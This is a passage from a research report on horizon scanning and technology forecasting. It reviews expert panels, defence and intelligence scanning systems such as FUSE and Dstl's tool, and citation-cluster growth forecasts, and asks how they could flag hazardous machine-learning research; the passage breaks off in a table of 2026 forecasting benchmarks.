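The World Health Organization (WHO) commissioned a scan, published in 2021, that was closer to the subject of hazardous research. According to CSER's summary, an international group of experts chose 15 priorities from life-science developments that could raise dual-use concerns over the next two decades. *Dual-use research of concern guidelines* (Sett, 2024), written for a network of virus collections, describes some of them. For the next five years, the experts were concerned about cloud laboratories, where customers order experiments over the internet. About ten years out, they expected higher risk from deep learning and other computational methods that might need no laboratory work.

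Cloud laboratories were also on the 2020 bioengineering list, again within five years. Luke Kemp both led the 2020 scan and prepared WHO's report, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

Sponsors may influence the results too. *WHO and artificial intelligence* (Tucker, 2025) examines eight WHO foresight documents, including the dual-use scan. The documents rarely described AI as a powerful, transformative or even existential force, and did so mostly in their introductions. Their substance concerned specific uses of AI in healthcare. Tucker argues that WHO uses framing and expert input to support its existing policies, but published documents can't show whether WHO steered anyone. A more innocent explanation is that organisers of these scans ask for specific issues rather than Level 1 issues such as "AI could transform everything".

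Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026), in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, used a group Delphi, a different kind of exercise from a horizon scan, to study how synthetic biology, AI and other technologies might together enable biological weapons. The researchers chose the topics, interviewed each expert, turned the answers into a survey, ran it twice and held two online workshops. They wanted agreement on threats and policies, so they removed questions from the second survey once the panel had agreed on them.

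Of the 25 experts invited to the panel, all from German-speaking countries, 13 gave interviews, 12 answered the surveys and 10 joined the workshops. The researchers left out specialists in AI and the other converging technologies to focus on biosecurity. The panel still picked AI protein-design tools, machine learning for predicting chemical reactions, and large language models as the most relevant converging technologies. The interviews took place in early 2024, only three years after WHO's experts had placed deep learning about ten years away. This hints that WHO's experts put AI too far in the future, although a technology can be relevant well before it is dangerous.

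Some of the agreement that Sabra and colleagues report is weak. For full consensus, they required 75% of the panel to choose the same answer on a scale, but they also recognised a "weak tendential consensus", in which 75% fall within three neighbouring answers. On a five-point scale, twelve people answering at random would meet this weaker standard about half the time.

They also worked out a fourth attack scenario with the panel, involving a virus, but withheld the results as a possible information hazard, meaning true information that could do harm if it spread. Anyone who scans for hazardous machine-learning research would also have to decide whether to publish what they find.

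### How often the warnings held up

The longest record comes from conservation. In 2006, the ecologist Bill Sutherland noticed that President George W. Bush had announced a biofuels programme whose environmental harms conservationists had not discussed. Sutherland and Ockendon recall in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that conservationists could have foreseen the programme had they been looking. That thought led to an annual scan, beginning with Sutherland, Clout and colleagues' *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*.

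Ten years later, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten years on*, traced the 15 issues from that first scan through the scientific literature and the news. They judged that five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. They also reported that 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of most of the issues and more involved in them.

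The scan was right on 11 of 15 issues (73%) if a moderate effect counts as a success, and on a third of them if only widespread effects count. With only 15 issues, the underlying success rate by the looser standard could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

Results from health look similar. Kemp and colleagues cite a review of a long-term Delphi study whose forecasts proved accurate on 14 of 18 issues (78%). In *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, researchers checked 20-year forecasts in two disease areas and judged 15 of 17 to be about right or at least right in direction.

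These figures are respectable, but they mostly measure precision. A hazard scanner also needs to know recall, the share of real hazards that drew a warning. Of the three studies, only the 20-year health study counted omissions, and its researchers found three important innovations that the forecasters had missed. If each sound forecast counts as one innovation, recall was 15 out of 18, or 83%. This is encouraging, but the forecasters had to cover only two disease areas, both well studied. Measuring recall for the conservation scan would require listing every issue that became important after 2009 and checking how many were among the scan's 15.

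Eight of the nine people who wrote the ten-year conservation review had also written the original scan. Even honest reviewers could be biased in this position, because "moderate" is vague and people tend to remember what they meant by it. Outsiders could grade the issues instead, ideally mixed with issues the scan hadn't chosen, without knowing which were which.

Vague wording makes grading harder still. *Delphi method applicability in drug foresight* revisited a drug-policy Delphi from 2009–2011 and found that some statements combined a predicted change with a reason for it. If the change happened for another reason, a grader could defend calling the prediction right or wrong. Nobody had set up monitoring at the time, so the later study relied on data that others had collected for other purposes.

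The 2017 bioengineering scan has a similar weakness. Its organisers grouped issues by when they would become relevant, though they admitted that relevance is "a subjective and fuzzy measure". They put human genome editing within five years, and the first genome-edited babies were born in 2018, as the National Academies note. They put platform technologies for fighting pandemics more than ten years away, but by May 2020 researchers were already using such platforms to develop many of the candidate vaccines for COVID-19. The panel had picked an important subject but badly misjudged its timing. This forecast would count as a success if graded only on its subject, even though a government that relied on the date would have been unprepared.

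None of these figures has a comparison group. Many plausible topics in a growing field will attract more papers and news over ten years, so 11 out of 15 might be impressive or ordinary. The rejected issues could serve as a comparison. Kemp and colleagues published their anonymised score sheets, so in 2030 someone could check whether the 20 chosen issues had mattered more than the roughly 63 rejected ones. If they hadn't, the scoring and discussion would have added little to the original brainstorm.

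Kemp and colleagues also defend the IDEA protocol by citing early studies in which it did well against prediction markets, where people bet on future events. But a prediction market needs a question that someone has already written down. Those studies therefore support the way IDEA combines estimates, but provide little evidence about whether a panel will think of the right issues.

Lead time is another limitation. According to Kemp and colleagues, the conservation scans identified microplastics, cultivated meat and gene editing for invasive species about six years before they captured public attention. Plastic was already in the oceans when the first panel met, so in that case the scans came before public attention but after the pollution had begun.

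### Would the method suit machine learning?

Several panels have already considered AI, usually for its effects on another field. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2026) includes low-power AI chips that could improve wildlife monitoring among its 15 issues, along with the unknown effects of mirror biomolecules. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* (Seymour, Tolley and colleagues, 2026) includes two AI issues among its ten, one of which is planners trusting AI analyses they lack the expertise to check. CSER also credits horizon-scanning techniques with influencing its report on malicious uses of AI. A scan of machine-learning research itself would need a different panel and a much faster timetable.

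Money is unlikely to be the obstacle to running a scan. According to Sutherland and Ockendon, the conservation scan had an annual budget of £9,000 and often spent less. The figure is low because it excludes participants' time. If each of the 26 panellists in the 2026 scan gave one working week, together they donated half a year of expert labour. Seymour and colleagues saved on travel by holding their seven-hour, 14-person discussion online.

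The slowness of these scans is a more serious problem. The 2017 bioengineering panel's results came out a year after it met, and the 2020 panel's came out more than seven months after. Sabra and colleagues published 26 months after their first interviews. In machine learning, AI systems saturated a benchmark on reproducing research results within 15 months. An annual scan would also have to cover nearly half a million arXiv papers at the current rate.

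Much of the delay comes from writing and publishing a journal article, which a scanner could skip. WHO's *Emerging trends and technologies* (2022), a separate scan of general public health, also shows how to shorten the discussion. Because of the pandemic, its organisers replaced the workshop with an online forum that ran for about two weeks, with two live two-hour meetings. Participants had to attend one meeting and comment on at least half of the issues. The scan started with 29 contributors and 58 issues after merging, and finished with 16 contributors and 15 issues.

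An exercise repeated every three months could lose participants in the same way. Few groups repeat such exercises. Only a handful of the studies covered by *Past speculations of the future*, a review of health-technology forecasting, had been repeated or updated. The most regular was a Japanese survey that has run every five years since 1971.

Choosing the experts would be difficult too. Sutherland and Ockendon say they have particularly struggled to find people with a good grasp of a wide range of new technologies. In machine learning, many of those people work for companies that would rather they didn't discuss unpublished work, and that might lose money if a panel called their main research direction hazardous. WHO asked its participants to declare their interests, which is a sensible minimum. A panel with only outsiders would have fewer conflicts of interest but would hear about some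 developments late.

Seniority is a poor guide to who should join a horizon-scanning panel. Specialists who advised the National Academies said that age, publications and years of experience don't explain how well someone estimates unknown quantities, and that expertise falls off sharply outside a person's narrow field. People do better when they draw on varied sources and are less sure of themselves. Organisers can also test candidates on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. A machine-learning panel might therefore include a few good generalists and someone who knows how stalkers or fraudsters operate.

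Discussion among such a mixed group could reveal hazards that no single paper contains. In the sound-location story, if one panellist had proposed the birdsong coordinates as an issue, another who worked on hearing aids might have mentioned that separating speech from background noise was nearly solved. However, somebody has to propose the issue before the group can discuss it.

General methods would be the hardest to handle. Sutherland and Ockendon find that specific issues, such as invasive lionfish spreading through the Atlantic, do best in horizon scans. A cheaper way to train any model has no specific consequence, so a panel might reject it as too broad. The organisers could reserve a few places for general methods and ask what each would make possible.

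A quarterly version might use a standing panel of about 30, with a few members replaced each time. Suppose that every quarter each member spends three hours finding and describing issues, two scoring the long list, four researching other people's issues, four in discussion and one scoring again. That is 14 hours per member each quarter, or 1,680 hours a year for the whole panel, roughly one full-time job. Spending one minute on every paper that arXiv receives in three months would take longer.

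Even if each member read 500 abstracts a quarter and no two members read the same one, the panel would cover only about one paper in eight. It would therefore work better as the judging step of a scanning system than as the whole system.

The organisers should also fix the problems that make past scans hard to grade. They could score severity separately from novelty, carry rejected issues forward, and give each flag a dated prediction that an outsider can check, such as "by June 2028, free software will identify where a ten-second voice recording was made to within one kilometre". They would also need a private channel for issues too dangerous to publish, with a record of the panel's decisions so that someone can eventually grade those warnings too.

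## How do defence and intelligence agencies watch for technological surprise?

An expert panel can judge possible hazards, but it can't read everything, so something else has to find them. Defence and intelligence agencies have worked on that problem for years. They want to avoid surprise, usually from an adversary who has an unexpected technology or uses an ordinary one in an unexpected way.

The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, uses "technology surprise" for any disruptive and unexpected development in science or technology. In techUK's *Scanning the horizon for the next technology surprise* (2025), the office gives the public release of ChatGPT as an example. It says surprise can come from a breakthrough, from a new use or rapid adoption of existing technology, or from a combination of technologies, as in the sound-location story.

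Agencies trying to avoid surprise have a different aim from people looking for research that endangers everyone. Dewey Murdick, who managed a US intelligence programme on emerging technology, described its mission as "maintaining an intelligence advantage" in ODNI's *IARPA Launches New Program* (2011). An agency with that mission might fund a dangerous line of research to get the results first. It also has good reason to keep a warning secret, because publishing it would show rivals what the agency knows. Someone scanning for hazards would usually want less of the research, or a safer version of it, and would want the warning to reach the researchers.

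The search is much the same in both cases, though. Both kinds of scanner have to find a few important papers among many ordinary ones before their importance is obvious.

### A forecast that never finishes

In the late 2000s, the Pentagon's research office and the Defense Intelligence Agency asked the National Research Council, then the working arm of the US National Academies, how to build a system for forecasting disruptive technologies. US forces had met adversaries who used technologies not traditionally associated with weaponry. The council's committee answered in two reports, the first of which was *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). The committee thought a forecast was valuable for reducing surprise rather than for predicting the future correctly. It called a system "persistent" if it keeps collecting information and revising its forecasts, unlike an expert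 panel that stops work once it has published.

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010) recommends starting a forecast with a story about a disruptive event, whereas most forecasters start with a technology and ask where it might lead. In one example, a disgruntled researcher designs herbicide-resistant weeds and releases them across the American Midwest. Analysts then work backwards from the event, a method called backcasting, and list what would have to happen first. Each item on the list becomes a signpost to monitor.

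For the sound-location program, the story might be "a violent man finds his former partner from a voice message". The signposts would work much like the biodefence committee's table of bottlenecks. One signpost would be a set of recordings with exact coordinates, so the birdsong collection would have triggered the system at month 7.

The committee believed the people most likely to be affected by a disruption would write the most powerful narratives. It also wanted contributors from many countries, writing in their own languages, and more young researchers, whom forecasters tend to overlook in favour of established experts.

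Next, the operators set a threshold for each signal. The National Research Council committee advised low thresholds for signals of high-impact events and high thresholds for the rest. A little arithmetic shows why. If *p* is the probability that a paper points to a real hazard, *L* the loss that an expert could prevent by reading it, and *c* the cost of the reading, then the paper is worth reading when

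*pL* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*L*.

Suppose an expert needs one hour to read a paper. If the preventable loss is worth 100 hours of expert time, the paper should have at least a 1% chance of mattering to justify the reading, and if the loss is worth 10,000 hours, a 0.01% chance is enough. For a catastrophe, the threshold is so low that nearly every paper passes, so in practice the number of available experts limits how many papers are read.

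Signposts can only help detect events that somebody has imagined, so the committee also wanted tools to find outliers and weak signals, meaning early hints of change that typically become stronger when combined with others. One place to look for them is among papers that few people cite or that have few links to established topics.

According to the committee, reviews of disruptive events often find that all the necessary information was available beforehand. Its second report cites the attacks of 11 September 2001. Intelligence staff and the novelist Tom Clancy had both imagined airliners as weapons years earlier, but nobody had a forecasting system that looked for signs of such a plot, such as flight students who wanted to learn to take off but not to land. The example is persuasive, but it was chosen in hindsight. A system that tracked thousands of alarming stories would also find signs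 of many that never came true.

The committee only proposed its design, and the existing systems it could examine were disappointing. Its sponsors had already paid for Signtific, a forecasting platform that collected ideas from the public. The committee found Signtific's output "of no use" for forecasting disruptive technologies, partly because the data lacked detail and didn't record where ideas came from. National Academies reviewers found another scan insightful but not very surprising, because it mostly covered well-understood technologies.

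### FUSE, an attempt to automate the search

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds risky research for US intelligence agencies. From 2011 to 2017 it ran FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition), with teams led by BAE Systems, Columbia University, Raytheon BBN and SRI International. The programme started from the hypothesis that a new technical capability leaves traces in public papers and patents before it is fully developed, and that software can find those traces.

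*FUSE* (Murdick, 2010), a set of slides for prospective contractors, describes planned software that would read the full text of tens of millions of documents, whereas existing tools mostly used titles and other summary data. The software would record each document's methods, equipment, funders and collaborators, and the tone of its citations to earlier work. It would then combine these details across related documents, track them over time and look for patterns such as a sudden upturn or a plateau. It would turn the patterns into scores and give analysts a ranked list of technical areas, with the evidence behind each.

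The scores were meant to show whether something had triggered a new capability, whether that capability was maturing, and whether anyone had applied it. One of Murdick's examples was DNA microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once. Their inventors applied for a patent in 1989 and published in *Science* in 1991. Papers exploring applications appeared in 1993, and a commercial chip followed in 1994. Detecting the patent application would have given five years' warning of the chip.

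Murdick set ambitious targets for the software. It was to process a month of new publications within 24 hours, and experts were to judge more than 80% of its top entries worth a closer look. IARPA's later description, *FUSE*, states that the system was to cover English and Chinese, and that its output had become a ranked list of technical terms within emerging areas.

Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) recall in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* that the main challenge for FUSE's managers was finding a "robust and defensible" way to define and measure performance. FUSE tried comparing the software's rankings with expert opinion and with how often researchers later used the terms it had picked. Neither method is ideal for detecting surprises, because experts may give low marks to something they have never heard of, and counting later usage favours whatever became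 popular.

Klavans and colleagues also describe several technical problems:

- **Small numbers.** A term that goes from two papers to eight has quadrupled, while one that goes from 2,000 to 3,000 has grown by only half. The tiny topics can swamp the list.
- **Arbitrary cutoffs.** If "emerging" means growth of at least 50%, a topic that grows by 49% counts as a failure and one that grows by 51% as a success.
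- **Leaks from the future.** Developers test such software on old data. If those data contain anything from later years, such as groups of papers formed using later citations, the software will seem to have foreseen what it had already seen.

The software's forecasts also had to make sense to the analysts who would use them. After consulting potential users, the team chose a benchmark from storm forecasting.

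FUSE's approach has two further limitations for anyone looking for hazards. Murdick defined a technical area as a set of about 100 or more related documents, so the three papers in the sound-location story would have been far too few. The approach also relies on growth, but a harmless topic can grow quickly, and a hazardous method may need only one good paper. Defining success would probably be even harder for a hazard scanner, who can't just count how often people use a term.

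### What government analysts asked for

While FUSE was running, IARPA paid the Institute for Defense Analyses to find out what its future customers wanted. For *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government*, Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta (2016) interviewed staff at eleven federal bodies, including the CIA, the Air Force's research office, the National Institutes of Health and the office that decides which technologies need export controls.

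Most of these bodies had not automated any of their technology forecasting. Several had software for sorting publications or finding gaps in research funding, but it only described current research. The Energy Information Administration used a computer model to forecast energy supply and demand, but not technology.

The people interviewed mostly wanted a good summary of what had already happened, and few wanted predictions. They had more to read than they could manage, and some technologies developed too quickly for them to follow. Some interviewees also wanted a way to follow a technology as its name changed, which would matter to a scanner who relies on keywords. A search for "connectionism", a popular term in the 1980s, would miss most current work on neural networks.

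They also wanted alerts when a chosen indicator passed a set level, an idea close to the National Research Council's signposts and thresholds. Some were interested in estimates of how likely an early technology was to become dual-use, or useful for both civilian and military purposes. Staff at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which deals with weapons of mass destruction, said their way of spotting threats relied on anecdotes and wasn't rigorous. An early estimate of dual-use potential would have given them more time to respond.

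People varied widely in what they trusted. A few preferred software because they thought it free of human prejudice, while others trusted only experts they already knew. Almost everyone relied heavily on experts. One person pointed out that nobody can question a computer model or hold it accountable for a bad forecast. Sylak-Glassman and colleagues found no case in which the decision-maker also worked closely with the forecasting tool. An analyst always acted as the intermediary, and the forecast was usually background information rather than the reason for a decision.

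The interviews are ten years old and cover only eleven bodies. Language models have since made summaries far easier to produce, but they haven't solved the accountability problem, which a machine-learning scanner could also face. A laboratory asked to delay a paper will want to know who made the judgement and why, and a high score from software would be a poor explanation.

### How accurate are technology forecasts?

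*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Shorter-range forecasts did better, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were the most accurate overall. But experts produced the highest number of forecasts that eventually came true. The researchers concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

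Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, examined forecasts made much further ahead. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. One was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. Ten senior US Army scientists independently judged the statements' accuracy. They skipped any outside their expertise and could give partial credit. Where the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the best-informed judges.

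The two studies seem to contradict each other:

| | Fye and colleagues | Kott and Perconti |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Up to about 20 years | 20 to 30 years |
| What counted as success | The event happened close to the predicted year | The technology was ready, on sale or in use somewhere by 2020 |
| Result | 38–39% for forecasts up to 10 years ahead, 14% for longer ones | 76% on average |

Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies defined success. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the time horizon in either direction, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 had to come true between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti would have given a forecast for 2020 just as much credit if the technology had arrived in 2001. That definition is reasonable for an army planning its research budget, but not for hazard scanning, because a scanner who expects 20 years of lead time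 could get only one.

Other choices also affect the 76%. Kott and Perconti dropped vague statements, which is sensible but may favour forecasters who knew their subject. They removed caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became "will be available". They published in 2018, so the judges marked forecasts with two years left to run. Some of the statements nearly contradict each other. One forecaster said there would be no laser weapons on ground or air platforms, while two others expected an aircraft with a laser that could destroy another aircraft. A reader in the 1990s had to choose whom to believe, and the average mark does not show this.

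*How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considers both studies and concludes that they are hard to learn much from. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and there was no good baseline to compare them with. Without a baseline, a forecaster can have an excellent record just by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. Open Philanthropy then commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) to check at least 400 more forecasts, but found those results difficult to learn from as well.

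### Why a good score says little about surprises

Like most reviewers of expert panels, Kott and Perconti did not count developments that nobody had predicted, though they consider such a miss "just as serious" as a wrong forecast.

Counting the misses would help only somewhat, because an agency can predict most developments and still miss every surprise. Suppose an agency lists 100 developments that it expects, and 80 of them happen, along with five that nobody expected. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 80 out of 85, or 94%, even though it missed all five surprises. To learn whether it can detect surprises, the agency has to score them separately, for example by asking outsiders beforehand which developments they already expect.

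Forecasts also seem to be most accurate where they can follow a steady trend. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 87%, against 65% for physical ones, such as guns and armour. They cite an earlier study of predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the predictions about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. The study's author suspected that computing was easier to predict because its costs were already falling steadily and its capabilities rising.

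A trend can be predictable even when its causes are not, so predictable trends in military technology may be less encouraging for machine learning than they seem. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, combined data on weapons from the longbow to the modern tank. He measured the energy each could direct at a target per unit of time, relative to its weight. That figure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years after that. Kott argues that disruptive inventions keep such a curve going, because each older technology eventually stops improving.

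If he is right, a forecaster could have extended the curve successfully without knowing that anyone would invent the tank. Similarly, Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly training compute requirements fall is useful for planning but doesn't identify the papers that will produce next year's reduction.

### What defence agencies run now

The most relevant current system belongs to the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Its analysts used to read up to 800 articles a month and found about 1% of them useful. According to the Government Analysis Function's *Innovative Horizon Scanning Identifies the Science and Technology of the Future*, software now sorts more than 300,000 articles a month for them, and up to 40% of what they read is useful.

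The software groups millions of papers into 1,000 topics and 50,000 sub-topics, then looks for papers with weak links to the rest, since these may be new or disruptive. It filters articles by date and by more than 200 key phrases. Large language models then assess the documents against a range of criteria. Defence scanning therefore already uses language models for work that the National Research Council committee assigned to people in 2010, when it considered humans better at interpreting language.

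Dstl's system handles more than seven times as many articles a month as arXiv receives, so the number of machine-learning papers is no longer a good reason not to scan them. The improvement from 1% to 40% is harder to interpret. "Up to" suggests that 40% is a best case, and the figure measures precision, so recall could have fallen at the same time. The noise-pollution preprint, for example, might have stood out for its weak links and then failed the phrase filter. "Useful" also covers opportunities for the armed forces, not just threats, so a hazard scanner would need different criteria and its figure might well be lower.

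Dstl also uses fiction. Its *Science fiction prepares military for complex and unpredictable future of technology* (2026) describes stories meant to get defence staff thinking about topics such as robotic policing and antibiotic-resistant infections. This resembles the National Research Council's advice to begin with narratives, though a story needs signposts before anyone can use it for scanning.

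NATO has made foresight part of its science strategy, under the heading "Anticipate and Invest" (NATO, 2025). Its main public product, the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, is much broader than Dstl's. It covers six trends, including a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology, and rates the likely impact and timing of each. These trends may help leaders set priorities but are too general to point to any particular line of research. According to *A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045*, the method is also opaque and gives too little weight to disruptive ideas.

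Another NATO exercise, the 2023 Strategic Foresight Analysis, drew on 800 participants and AI-assisted scanning tools, according to *Strategic Foresight in NATO and Strategic Commands*. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) combines horizon scanning and data analysis with military expertise, then explores how several technologies might be used together. Exploring these combinations is the step most likely to catch a hazard like the sound-location program.

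The Pentagon's Office of Technical Intelligence was already developing tools for technology watch and horizon scanning at the time of the 2016 interviews. Its staff wanted the tools to become predictive, with experts refining the output. That account is too old to show what US agencies use today, and some of their current work is presumably classified.

Outsiders find it hard to learn from defence scanning because the work is secret and agencies have little reason to publish what they missed. A public scanner of machine-learning research could do better by borrowing a test from the original FUSE plan. Murdick intended to measure recall by adding known past cases, both real successes and false starts, and checking where the software ranked them. A hazard scanner could be tested in the same way on old papers that later turned out to matter, provided that the software is given only information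 available at the time. This is difficult to ensure with a language model, which may have learned from its training data which papers turned out to matter.

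## Can anyone predict which research topics will take off?

Researchers have tested hundreds of thousands of forecasts of how fast scientific topics will grow, far more than anyone has checked for expert panels. A reliable growth forecast would help someone scanning for hazardous directions decide where to spend scarce expert time, though fast growth doesn't necessarily mean danger. Most of these forecasts come from counting papers and citations. In 2026 several groups also tested whether language models can predict what researchers will do next.

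### Sorting papers into research clusters

Anyone forecasting a topic's growth first has to decide which papers belong to it. Official subject categories are too broad, and keywords go out of date. Klavans and colleagues used citations instead. Their software looks for research clusters, which are groups of papers that cite one another much more often than they cite anything else.

The approach goes back to Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who thought that patterns of communication, including citations, would reveal the real communities in science. He guessed that each might have about a hundred members. Nobody could sort millions of papers this way until 2012, when better software appeared. Klavans and colleagues used about a billion citation links to build their newer map, which sorts 43.3 million papers into 104,677 clusters of roughly 400 papers each on average. Their older map,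 which they built on data up to 2012 and kept adding to, has 38.7 million papers in 91,726 clusters.

A new paper goes into the cluster it cites most often, so the three papers in the sound-location story would probably be in three different clusters.

Discoveries usually change existing clusters before they create new ones. After 2004, when physicists found a scalable way to make graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, researchers in existing graphite clusters quickly took up the material. Others then moved in from related topics such as carbon nanotubes, and many of the clusters they left began to shrink. Klavans and colleagues think that tracking who enters and leaves a cluster might improve forecasts, but they had no indicator for it.

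### What counts as exceptional growth

The forecasts concern a cluster's share of all papers published in a year, which prevents the general growth of science from making every topic look successful. A cluster's peak year is the year, up to the date of the forecast, in which its share was highest. Growth is exceptional if the share rises by at least 8% a year from the peak year to the target year, which is three years after the forecast:

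annual growth = (share in target year ÷ share in peak year)^(1 ÷ years between them) − 1.

Suppose a cluster's share of all papers peaked at 0.010% in 2013, and a forecaster makes a prediction in 2014 for 2017. If the share reaches 0.014% in 2017, it has grown by a factor of 1.4 in four years, or 8.8% a year compounded, and the cluster qualifies. If the share reaches only 0.013%, it has grown 6.8% a year and the cluster doesn't qualify.

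Measuring from the peak stops a cluster from qualifying just because it recovered from a bad year. One cluster in the study grew 14.8% a year from its low point but only 6.3% a year from its earlier peak. But old ideas hardly ever qualify when they revive. A topic that peaked ten years before the forecast would need to reach 2.7 times its previous record share (1.08¹³). Of 13,150 larger clusters that had peaked more than five years earlier, only four met the standard. This matters for hazard scanning because cheaper computing can make an abandoned method practical again.

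The 8% threshold is a convention that Klavans and colleagues adapted from business analysts, who traditionally use 10% revenue growth to pick out promising markets. Scientific output was growing by about 2% a year, so 8% growth in share meant about 10% growth in papers.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Most clusters don't grow exceptionally, so a forecaster who always answered "no" would be right about 96% of the time while giving no warnings at all. Klavans and colleagues therefore used a measure from weather forecasting that ignores correct "no" answers:

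accuracy score = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives + misses).

Their threshold for success was a score of 25%, roughly what meteorologists achieve when they predict major storms three days ahead. The score is the number of correct warnings divided by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and missed cases. For example, if 100 clusters are going to grow exceptionally and a forecaster issues 150 warnings, of which 50 are right, the forecaster has caught half the cases and a third of the warnings were correct. The score is 50 ÷ (50 + 100 + 50), or 25%.

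The forecasts came from a simple formula with four inputs: how recently the cluster peaked, how young its papers are, whether they have begun to cite newer work than before, and how many of them appeared in 250 leading journals. The youth of the papers had the largest weight. The table gives the results for 2014 on the older map, for clusters with at least 20 papers that year. The base rates and accuracy scores are calculated from the published counts.

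| Field | Base rate | Precision | Recall | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied physics | 5.7% | 46% | 68% | 38% |
| Computing | 5.3% | 43% | 65% | 35% |
| Biochemistry | 3.6% | 42% | 62% | 34% |
| Medicine | 2.1% | 35% | 51% | 26% |
| Basic physics | 1.1% | 36% | 50% | 26% |
| Engineering | 5.6% | 34% | 50% | 25% |
| Sustainability | 3.7% | 31% | 46% | 22% |
| Infectious disease | 2.2% | 31% | 43% | 22% |
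| Civics (law, politics, economics) | 3.5% | 20% | 30% | 13% |

Six of the nine fields reached the threshold. In computing, a warning was right about eight times as often as a random pick would have been. Eight of the ten highest-scoring computing clusters took off, including the internet of things, which grew 55% a year. Civics did worst, and Klavans and colleagues suggest that news media and the internet might give earlier signs of growth there.

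These results probably make the method look slightly better than it is. The researchers set the formula's weights using the outcomes of forecasts from 2013 and 2014, so the test in the table isn't independent. With only four weights and about 160,000 observations, the resulting bias is likely to be small. They also set the number of warnings at 1.5 times the number of clusters that turned out to grow exceptionally, which nobody could know in advance. When they included clusters with fewer than 20 papers, neither map reached 25% in any year.

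The formula is also accurate largely because growing topics tend to keep growing. In the 2013 data, simply warning about every larger cluster that was then at its peak would have produced 5,397 warnings, of which 967 were right, and missed 210 cases. The formula beats that rule's score of 17%.

### From a good test to live use

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the formula into the Map of Science, a public tool run by its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) describes the model behind the tool. The model keeps the formula's weights, changes one component slightly, and uses 104.9 million papers from four databases, with less complete citation links. Its average accuracy score on three past periods was 17%. For AI clusters the average was 19%, but individual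 runs ranged from 8% to 43%. The range was wide mainly because the clustering software starts from a random point and draws the AI clusters differently each time, so an AI topic might get a warning in one run and not in the next.

ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* puts the model's precision in live use at only about 10%, which is worse than in the earlier tests. The change of measure doesn't explain the drop. The accuracy score used in the earlier tests includes misses in its denominator, so it can never be higher than precision, and a score of 17% means that at least 17% of the warnings in those tests were right.

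Depending on the base rate, the old model's 10% was somewhere between barely better than chance and about three times as good, well below the factor of eight in the original computing results. In the data from 2015 to 2022 that CSET used to train a replacement, under 9% of clusters grew this fast. But that figure may include small clusters, which cross the threshold easily, since one with five papers needs only seven three years later. The old model considered only clusters with at least 20 papers in the past year, and Rahkovsky and colleagues expected 3–4% of these to grow exceptionally.

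CSET had meanwhile paid for a search for better indicators, and Boyack and Klavans (2022) compiled 81 candidate indicators across 20,747 clusters. A neural network with 141 inputs has since replaced the old model. Its inputs include past paper counts, the types of document in a cluster, and how many countries collaborate in it. ETO reports "huge gains in predictive power" over the old model on test data, but the new model lacks the old one's formula, which people could inspect.

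That test was easier than real forecasting because CSET drew the held-out fifth of the clusters from the same years as the training data. The network could have learned which kinds of topic boomed during the pandemic and scored well by recognising similar ones. A stricter test would train the network on early years and have it predict later ones. Its current forecasts cover 2026 to 2028, so nobody will know how precise they are before 2029.

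### Four tests for language models

Publication statistics say nothing about what a paper means. A language model can read the paper, notice a problem that several groups are stuck on and suggest what might solve it. Four benchmarks from 2026 test whether this helps with forecasting:

- **PreScience**, by Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PRESCIENCE*, covers 98,000 AI papers and seven kinds of prediction.
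- **CUSP**, by Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, covers individual advances in eight disciplines.
- **ForeSci**, by Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSci*, covers decisions about which AI research to pursue.
- **IdeaForecastBench**, by Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, compares lists of predicted ideas with later papers.

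| Benchmark | Size | Main models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScience | 98,000 papers, October 2023 to September 2025 | GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 models, small open models | GPT-5's predicted abstracts scored 5.6 out of 10 for similarity to the real ones |
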